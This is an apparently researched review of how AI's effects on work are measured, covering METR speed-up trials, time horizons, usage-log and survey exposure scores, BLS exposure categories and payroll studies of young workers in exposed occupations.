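METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task took. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown. The original slowdown is still a credible result for the developers in that study and the tools of early 2025, but it is poor evidence about AI at the end of 2026.

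A fixed task prevents developers from choosing which work to submit. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had AI, nobody had to agree to work without it. But this also means the pilot measures only the advantage of a newer model over an older one on one task, not the advantage over working without AI.

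### What a 50 per cent time horizon means

METR is also known for its time-horizon measure, which describes an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR runs the AI on many tasks with known human times and fits a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that the AI works for eight hours, or that it can do everything a person does in a working day.

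A simple version of the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the AI succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 90 per cent of tasks that take about 53 minutes. An employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to limit this system to tasks of about five minutes, even though its time horizon is eight hours.

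An AI that succeeds 50 per cent of the time can still be useful, but somebody has to check its work for failures. By GDPval's formula, trying such an AI first on an eight-hour task saves time only if running it and checking its work take less than four hours. If checking takes two hours and the AI's own time is negligible, the expected total is six hours, which saves a quarter of the time. The employer still needs somebody who can recognise a bad result and do the task properly.

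Time horizons also depend on tasks that researchers can specify and grade. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that test sets such as HCAST, which covers software work, include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate. Time horizons based on these test sets may therefore overstate how well AI handles long work. The measure may not apply at all to some kinds of work. When the Center for AI Safety tried a time-horizon analysis on freelance projects, the curve fitted poorly because longer projects were no harder for AI. AI can finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly.

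Even so, in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were advancing rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### From a passed test to a staffing decision

These trials measure how a particular AI system performed on a sample of work at a particular date. GDPval, for example, excludes tasks that need a conversation, personal data or a company's own software, and answering a confused customer's billing query needs all three. A high GDPval score would give a call centre manager reason to run a trial with real callers, but the manager would still need the results of that trial before cutting staff.

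Even for work that a test covers, the score at which AI becomes worth using depends on costs. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project, about the average in the Remote Labor Index. Trying AI first costs $150, the Center for AI Safety's spending limit per project for Fable 5. If AI succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, it saves an average of $95 in freelance fees, which is less than it costs. At 41.3 per cent it saves $248, so trying AI first pays off as long as checking the work and waiting for it cost less than $98. This assumes that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of Manus. But it shows that clients may start sending work to AI first while it still fails on most projects. How much work freelancers then lose also depends on how many more projects clients commission at the lower cost, which neither benchmark measures.

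## Usage logs and worker surveys

Researchers measure AI adoption by analysing AI companies' logs of what people ask their systems to do, or by surveying workers. The two methods can give very different results for the same job. A score calculated from Anthropic's logs ranks customer service representatives second among US occupations for exposure to AI, but in a national survey only 30 per cent of them said they used generative AI at work.

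### From a conversation to an occupational score

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated that score for Anthropic and called it observed exposure. They used data from August and November 2025 on conversations with Claude and on the requests that companies' own software sends it through an application programming interface (API). A classifier matches each conversation or request to the O*NET task it most resembles. Four rules then turn the counts into a score for each occupation:

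1. The task must have a 2023 rating of at least 0.5, meaning that AI could halve the time it takes, with extra software if necessary.
2. The task must appear in Claude's work-related traffic at least 100 times, which Mouchel and colleagues put at about 0.0025 per cent of the total.
3. A task that meets both conditions gets a weight of 1 if all the recorded use is automated, 0.5 if Claude only assists people, and something in between for a mixture. Every other task gets 0.
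4. The occupation's score is the average of these weights, with each task counted according to its share of working time.

The table applies the rules to a simplified, imaginary version of a customer service job.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | Recorded uses | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering billing queries | 50% | 0.5 | 40,000, mostly automated | 0.9 | 0.45 |
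| Keeping records of calls | 20% | 1 | 3,000, all assistive | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Referring grievances to other departments | 10% | 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging faulty goods | 20% | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The job's observed exposure is 0.55, or 55 per cent "coverage". This does not mean that AI does 55 per cent of the work or that 55 per cent of representatives use it. Billing queries would contribute the same 0.45 even if the logs contained only 100 uses, with the same mix. Among real occupations, computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers are third, at 67 per cent.

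The weights depend heavily on judgement. A representative who has Claude write a whole reply may count as automating the task, even if she uses the time saved to help more customers. The shares of working time are also uncertain, because Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate them. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) notes that researchers have only weak measures of how workers divide their effort between tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory report that other reasonable choices barely change the order of occupations, but as with the judged scores, a stable order does not show that the level is right.

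### What the gap between 94 and 33 per cent contains

In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory rate 94 per cent of the work as feasible for AI, but Claude's recorded use covers only 33 per cent. They conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, and they suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks slow its spread. For example, authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory have never observed Claude doing it.

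Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap, but the scoring rules would produce one even without it. If people used Claude to assist with every feasible task and automated none, coverage would be only 47 per cent. For the same reason, coverage of 33 per cent could mean people use Claude for tasks filling anywhere from 33 to 66 per cent of working time.

The threshold of 100 uses is also harder to reach for tasks in small occupations. A task specific to a job with 5,000 workers needs 560 times as much recorded use per worker as one specific to the 2.8 million customer service representatives. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 per cent of the tasks they could match scored above zero. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, that people use another company's product, or that the task is too rare to show up. About 30 per cent of US workers are in occupations with no coverage.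 These include cooks and lifeguards, for whom zero is probably close to the truth.

The 94 per cent figure may be too high, because it also counts tasks that need extra software. Among tasks rated as feasible in 2023, the ratings barely predict which ones people use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues found that, between a feasible task with recorded use and one without, the ratings ranked the used task higher about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The ratings are better at identifying work for which people don't use Claude, since tasks rated as not feasible account for only 3 per cent of its use.

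The score can also overstate AI use. Once a task passes the threshold, it counts as covered for everyone in the occupation, even if most of them have never used AI. Massenkoff and McCrory plan to track how the gap narrows over time, but with logs from only one company, they cannot tell whether coverage rose because more work moved to AI or because programmers switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

### How Microsoft's score differs

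In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) created a similar score from conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. They matched the conversations to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, and separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If a representative asks how to word a refusal, for example, her goal is to answer a customer, while the AI's action is to give advice. The score also accounts for how often Copilot succeeds and whether it handles at least a moderate part of the activity.

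This approach improves on a 2023 guess about feasibility by using Copilot's recorded success. A drawback is that many occupations share the same broad activities. A waiter and a software salesperson both give customers information about products, so the salesperson's conversations can raise the waiter's score. This may be why food preparation and serving jobs average 0.17 on Microsoft's scale, more than half the 0.30 for computer and mathematical jobs. In the national survey, none of the workers whose job includes presenting menus or food information to customers said they used AI for that task.

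### Whose conversations the logs contain

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) measures how far Claude's users differ from the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 per cent of US jobs but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of its API traffic. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 per cent of jobs but 0.7 per cent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each of ten exposure scores based on Claude and Copilot data, using 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. With the scores they had not corrected for unrepresentative users, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points after 2022. The largest of these estimates was 1.9 times the smallest.

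The two extremes behind this factor of 1.9 both come from consumer Claude, in data releases 14 months apart, although Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the choice of platform. Both appear to use each occupation's raw share of conversations, a cruder measure than observed exposure. When Yin and Ogut applied a version of Anthropic's formula to all five releases, the estimated falls ranged only from 0.08 to 0.12 points. They found negative estimates with consumer data and positive ones with API data, but none of the positive estimates was statistically significant. Six of the ten scores had pre-trends, so the estimates are better evidence about the scores than about AI's effect on jobs.

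Yin and Ogut's correction divides an occupation's score by its overrepresentation on the platform. Computer and mathematical workers' share of consumer Claude conversations is about 9.5 times their share of jobs, so an occupation in that group with a score of 0.38 would drop to 0.04 if it were as overrepresented as the group as a whole. The correction shrank the estimate based on Anthropic's score by 93 per cent, from a fall of 0.139 points to an insignificant fall of 0.010. It shrank the estimate based on Copilot, whose users are more representative of the workforce, by 42 per cent.

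The correction probably removes too much. Programmers are overrepresented on Claude partly because they use AI more than other workers, and dividing by their overrepresentation removes that difference along with the bias. Anthropic's formula already limits the bias, because extra conversations don't raise a task's score once the task has passed the threshold. After reweighting, the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. All three are very large occupations, and the number of people in a job should not affect how exposed each worker is.

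The choice of weights could matter a great deal to a government that uses exposure scores. In Yin and Ogut's simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, weighting occupations by their presence on Claude sent 39 per cent of the money to occupations that did not count as exposed under workforce weights.

### What workers say they use AI for

Unlike company usage logs, surveys can include people who don't use AI. The most detailed US evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They recruited adults aged 18 to 64 from a commercial online panel, set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weighted the answers to match official statistics. People who take paid online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, but the survey's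 estimates of ChatGPT use match those from a survey that sampled home addresses and included people without internet access.

Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important O*NET activities for their occupation and asked which ones they did, since asking each worker about thousands of possible tasks would be impractical. Workers selected 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then marked the activities it regularly helped with. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it.

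By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 per cent in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers. Use is widespread but shallow:

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | Less than 3% |
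| Above 70% | 16% | None |

The highest rate of AI use for any task was 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job, and occupation-level scores do not capture these differences. The task explained only 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44 per cent, although age, sex, race and education accounted for little of the increase.

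The judged scores are still moderately useful for predicting which occupations use AI. Eloundou and colleagues' β explained 40 per cent of the variation in adoption between occupations, and Felten and colleagues' score explained 53 per cent. The largest errors were in clerical work. Using the version of the 2023 score that fully counts extra software, Bick and colleagues predicted that 61 per cent of customer service representatives would use AI, about twice the actual share. They predicted 54 per cent for receptionists, but only 8 per cent used it. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, fixed procedures and limited technical skills may limit these workers' use of AI.

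Some of the surprises in the other direction may be survey errors. For example, the survey reports that 61 per cent of construction equipment operators use AI. It includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a sample that small would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The survey also misses AI that people use without noticing, such as automatic writing suggestions, so overall use is probably higher than reported.

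Surveys in other countries also find widespread use, although their questions differ. In Korea, 52 per cent of workers use generative AI for work, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' answers with the share of firms using AI in the same industry and country. The correlation was 0.86, which suggests that workers can report their own use reasonably well, at least on average.

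### Why logs and surveys disagree

A task's share of conversations depends on how common the task is, how many workers use AI for it and how many conversations each use takes. Suppose two tasks are equally common, but 20 per cent of workers use AI for the first and need ten conversations each time, while 40 per cent use it for the second and need two. The first task would produce 2.5 times as many conversations as the second, even though half as many workers use AI for it.

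Matching conversations to tasks is also difficult because the classifier usually does not know the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a study, under O*NET this would count as researching a topic in her field. A classifier may instead label it data analysis, which is not listed as a task for her occupation. OpenAI's classifier assigned more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT messages to editing written materials, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report.

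Bick and colleagues compared each activity's share of AI use in their survey with its share in the logs. The correlation was 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. These correlations overstate the disagreement because a few catch-all activities dominate the logs. One activity accounts for 61 per cent of the squared disagreement between the survey and the Claude logs. When Bick and colleagues compared only how the activities ranked, the correlations rose to 0.57, 0.40 and 0.35.

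The logs and the survey may both be right about customer service representatives. Massenkoff and McCrory say that the occupation's main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. If a company's chatbot resolves a billing query before it reaches a representative, the logs record the use, but she has nothing to report in a survey. If the company then cuts her job, she is also no longer among the workers surveyed about AI at work. A survey of workers can therefore miss the kind of use that is most likely to displace them. But API traffic may also come from software that only drafts replies for representatives.

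### Checking the score against official forecasts

Massenkoff and McCrory tested their observed exposure score against employment projections for 2024 to 2034 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten percentage points of coverage. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' 75 per cent coverage would grow 4.5 percentage points less than one with none. They call the relationship slight but take it as some validation of the score.

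The BLS projections are forecasts and could be wrong, so the score's agreement with them is not evidence that it predicts what actually happens. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past BLS projections predicted little better than extending existing trends would have. When they compared exposure with actual unemployment, they found no clear effect.

The two sets of expectations may not be independent either. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, which accompanies BLS's projections for 2025 to 2035, explains that BLS staff used estimates of AI exposure to decide which tasks and occupations to research first. If BLS looks for effects of AI because an occupation has a high exposure score, and then lowers its forecast, the forecast cannot independently confirm the score. Massenkoff and McCrory used the previous round of projections, and it is unclear whether BLS screened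 occupations the same way for that round, though its published case studies, based on what it knew in June 2024, show that it was already considering AI.

The 2023 scores alone did not correlate with the BLS projections. If BLS had simply copied well-known exposure scores into its forecasts, the most widely used score should have matched them too. The usage data therefore seem to add information, though it may be about automation in general. Observed exposure is high for occupations such as data entry, where scanning and text-recognition software were already replacing workers.

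The result also depends heavily on how researchers measure use. Yin and Ogut repeated the test and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in Anthropic's score was associated with projected growth 0.70 points lower, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. When they replaced the score with workers' reported use of AI from an earlier round of the national survey, higher use was associated with projected growth 1.67 points higher. One likely reason is that computer specialists use AI heavily and BLS expects demand for many of them to grow. Both results concern official forecasts, so neither shows what AI will do to these jobs.

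### The government's exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS published its own classification of occupations alongside the new projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* places 831 occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It combines five sources:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans' ability score
- Eloundou and colleagues' scores
- a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric
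- Anthropic's observed exposure
- Microsoft's applicability score

BLS first converts each source to percentile ranks, which puts the five on the same scale. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks from usage data. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort occupations into the four groups. BLS estimated the missing ranks for the 75 occupations that at least one source did not cover.

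Using several sources makes the result less dependent on one flawed score, but three of the five rely on the 2023 rubric, so they are not fully independent. If an occupation ranks at 0.80 and 0.78 on the two theoretical scores that use the rubric and at 0.40 on Felten and colleagues' score, the theoretical median is 0.78. An error in the rubric that inflated both scores would therefore inflate the median too, even if Felten and colleagues' score were accurate.

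BLS states clearly that the categories do not forecast employment, wages, productivity or adoption, and do not show whether AI helps workers or replaces them. The theoretical sources assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and the usage data may reflect early adopters. The categories are relative, so "very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than most others.

The new categories make circularity harder to avoid. Anthropic's score is now part of an official BLS product, and BLS uses exposure estimates to direct the research behind its projections. Any future agreement between the categories and the projections will therefore be weak evidence that either is accurate.

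So far, high exposure to AI does not always coincide with projected job losses. TechInformed, a technology news site, counts 206 occupations in the very high exposure group, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5 per cent by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, but employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4 per cent.

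## Employment records compared by occupational exposure

Payroll and survey records can show what has happened to workers in exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most studies of these records use a difference-in-differences design, which groups occupations by exposure score and compares how each group's outcomes changed after late 2022. If employment fell by 4 per cent in exposed occupations and grew by 3 per cent in the others, the estimate is a relative fall of 7 percentage points.

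The estimate equals AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether employment in the two groups grew at similar rates before 2022. Even if it did, something else, such as higher interest rates, may have affected exposed occupations more afterwards. The exposure score must also sort occupations correctly, and Yin and colleagues found that estimates change depending on which AI model rates the tasks.

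Comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations isolates the effect of AI only if AI doesn't change employment in the less exposed group. Suppose that, because of AI, a graduate who would have become a customer service representative takes a warehouse job instead. Exposed employment is then one job lower than it would have been and less exposed employment is one job higher, so the gap widens by two jobs although nobody is out of work. The comparison can also understate the effect of AI, because it misses any effect that is the same in both groups.

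### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the study at the centre of the debate, uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its title reflects the theory that the youngest workers will feel AI's effects first. An August 2026 update extended the study to June 2026. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms with ADP records for every month since January 2021. The study sorts occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by the GPT-4 version of the 2023 β score.

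The employment records show no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed quintile.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

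The table applies the study's growth rates to 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, of whom 57 per cent started in the two most exposed quintiles, as in the ADP sample. The 19 per cent figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 | 473 |
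| All jobs | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The shortfall in exposed jobs is 120, but their number fell by only 63 and total employment by only 20. The other 57 jobs in the shortfall are expected growth that did not occur. Counting them as displacement assumes that exposed jobs would have grown by 10 per cent without AI. That rate is too high if some of the 43 extra workers in less exposed jobs went there because they could not find exposed work.

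The 19 per cent is also not directly comparable with the 13 and 16 per cent in earlier versions of the study. The earlier figures came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm, while the new one is a simple comparison of growth rates. On the new measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown since then.

Most of the adjustment came through hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. A call centre that fits this pattern replaces fewer of the young representatives who leave, rather than laying more of them off.

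Some of the evidence points to AI in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's logs to distinguish occupations in which Claude mostly does the task (automated use) from those in which it mostly assists a person (assistive use). Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use, and the relationship was weaker among older workers. Assistive use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but occupations with a lot of automated use, such as data entry, may have been shrinking anyway.

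### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing is wrong for AI to be the main cause. Using the same exposure score, they found that vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and professional services, industries the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed quintile.

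A general hiring slowdown could also explain why only young workers fell behind, even if technology replaced none of them. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and goes a year without hiring or dismissing anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500, because 100 workers turn 26 and 100 turn 31.

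This is a serious problem for the ADP study, which uses older workers in the same occupations to check for other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. In these groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more similar in how much they depend on new recruits, so an economy-wide hiring freeze should not open such a gap. But a freeze that was deeper in exposed occupations still could. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which suggests that employers were not cutting junior roles in particular.

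Unemployment insurance claims show a similar early deterioration in exposed occupations. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of claiming began rising in these occupations in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's release. When they ignored interest rates, exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment risk after the release, but that effect disappeared once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

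The second regression is limited evidence because it compares only 22 broad occupational groups. Interest rates also rose just as chatbots were spreading, and the regression can do little to separate their effects. The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause of higher unemployment, because AI use kept growing from 2023 to 2025.

Unemployment claims don't include graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter the most exposed jobs, and this gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release. They were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general. However, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job was about 70 per cent smaller after the release, which is consistent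 with an effect of AI. The researchers had only estimated salaries and do not treat this result as causal.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded in their reply on timing, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that other factors probably caused at least part of the early decline. When they controlled for overall hiring at each firm, the decline in employment among exposed young workers did not become statistically significant until 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024, because companies could not buy ChatGPT Enterprise until August 2023.

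The researchers did not accept that interest rates explain the gap. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for this sensitivity barely changed the estimate. However, the sensitivity measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to how law firms and software companies responded to rate changes in 2022.

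The gap also persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. This makes it less likely that the cause was a correction of pandemic hiring in technology or a 2022 tax change that made American software developers more expensive to employ.

Employment in exposed occupations rose during the pandemic relative to other occupations, so part of its later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using firms with records since 2018, calculate that young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The remaining decline of about 17 points came later and continued after interest rates had peaked. The evidence on timing therefore explains the start of the decline much better than its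 continuation.

### Remote work and education

Working from home is another possible cause because it makes new recruits harder to supervise and train. Lambert and Schindler tested this in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) with 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Across occupations, suitability for remote work had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the 2023 exposure score.

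AI exposure and remote work each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring when considered separately. By 2025, a rise of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

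Lambert and Schindler also looked at actual remote work. Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. This is better evidence than another correlation between occupational scores, although firms that chose remote work may have differed in other ways. The results do not rule out large effects of AI, and they cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

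Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and got the same result. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and classified workers as junior by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and classified workers by age. A 35-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job would count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not in the ADP study.

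The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, a regression that includes both remote work and AI may attribute part of AI's effect to remote work.

Accounting for education reduces the ADP estimate much more than accounting for remote work does. The table shows how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed, between November 2022 and June 2026.

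| What the estimate accounts for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

None of the estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but they do not rule out an effect of AI. The estimate of −8.0 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The estimates are imprecise partly because exposed and less exposed occupations differ so much in education. In the least exposed quintile, graduates make up at most 35 per cent of any occupation.

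Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university. Controlling for education would then remove some of AI's effect from the estimate. But if the pandemic damaged students' skills, or demand for graduates fell for reasons other than AI, the smaller estimates that control for education are closer to the truth. The payroll records don't show which explanation is right, so the 19 per cent shortfall should not be treated as the central estimate of AI's effect.

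### Whether the payroll sample matches the country

The study's sample, drawn from ADP's customers, overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent in official national payroll figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024.

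| Change for young workers, most exposed relative to least exposed | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources show very similar declines in white-collar industries, so the decline there is probably not an artefact of ADP's customer base. They differ on schools, hospitals and government, where the national survey shows young people gaining exposed jobs. The Census Bureau's revision of its population weights may explain part of this difference. Without the weights, the national gap across all industries grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's 13.2.

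Missing job titles add further uncertainty about the size of the fall. About 30 per cent of the ADP records have no job title, and the researchers filled many of the gaps using the same worker's earlier or later job. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 12 per cent with these additions and by 8 per cent without them.

Summarizing the August revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge questions about what causes the gap and how well it represents the economy. They also report that estimates controlling for each firm's hiring, which supplied the headline figure in earlier versions, have become more sensitive to technical choices.

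*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, found a similar decline in online résumés from large firms in the United States and the European Union. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell by similar amounts in both places, after controlling for changes at each firm. This is evidence against purely American causes, such as the 2022 tax change, but it does not rule out remote work or higher interest rates, which also affected Europe.

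### Why unemployment has hardly moved

In Anthropic's study of observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because it counts people who want work and cannot find it. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 per cent who had none, and found no clear difference in how unemployment changed after ChatGPT's release.

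The smallest effect this comparison could detect was about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3 per cent, so the survey should reveal a rise to 6 per cent, comparable to the doubling of US unemployment in the 2007–2009 recession. But if the group contains 40 million workers, as many as 400,000 could become unemployed without a clear sign in the data.

A shortfall like the one in the ADP study could easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 would normally hold 8 per cent of exposed jobs. If 19 per cent of those jobs are missing, the shortfall is 1.5 per cent of all exposed jobs. If a third of the people who would have held them are unemployed, the exposed group's unemployment rate rises by only half a percentage point. The measured rise may be even smaller, because the survey records no previous occupation for graduates who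 have never worked. Others may have returned to university or taken a job in a less exposed occupation.

Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of entry into exposed occupations has averaged 14 per cent lower than in 2022, relative to occupations with no exposure. The result is barely statistically significant, and older workers show no such fall. The result fits the ADP finding reasonably well, because if young workers kept leaving exposed jobs at the same rate, a permanent 14 per cent fall in hiring would eventually shrink their number in those jobs by 14 per cent.

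According to a review from the think tank Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations, and the result was broadly the same across several exposure scores. They looked at workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs. Their finding sounds like the opposite of the ADP study's, but both can be true if firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

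Dominski and Lee estimate that employment falls by at least 5.6 percentage points for a ten-point rise in exposure, which is harder to reconcile with these results. Exposure scores differ between occupations by far more than ten points, so an effect that large should be plain in unemployment data unless most people who lost work stopped looking for it. More likely, the estimate includes the effects of other differences between exposed and less exposed workers.

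### Comparisons of pay and of the whole job market

Whether AI exposure appears to affect wages or employment can depend on how exposure is scored. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations using data on Claude use instead of judgements about which tasks AI could do. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The ADP study, by contrast, found lower employment and little change in base pay for young workers.

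The two studies also differ in the workers they cover and how they measure pay. ADP's base pay excludes bonuses and overtime, so a fall in either would not appear in the study. An average for a whole occupation can also hide a fall in employment among its youngest workers. But Edlich and Slok found their largest effect, a 24.3 per cent decline, among service workers, who rarely appear in Claude's logs, so AI is a doubtful explanation for the wage result.

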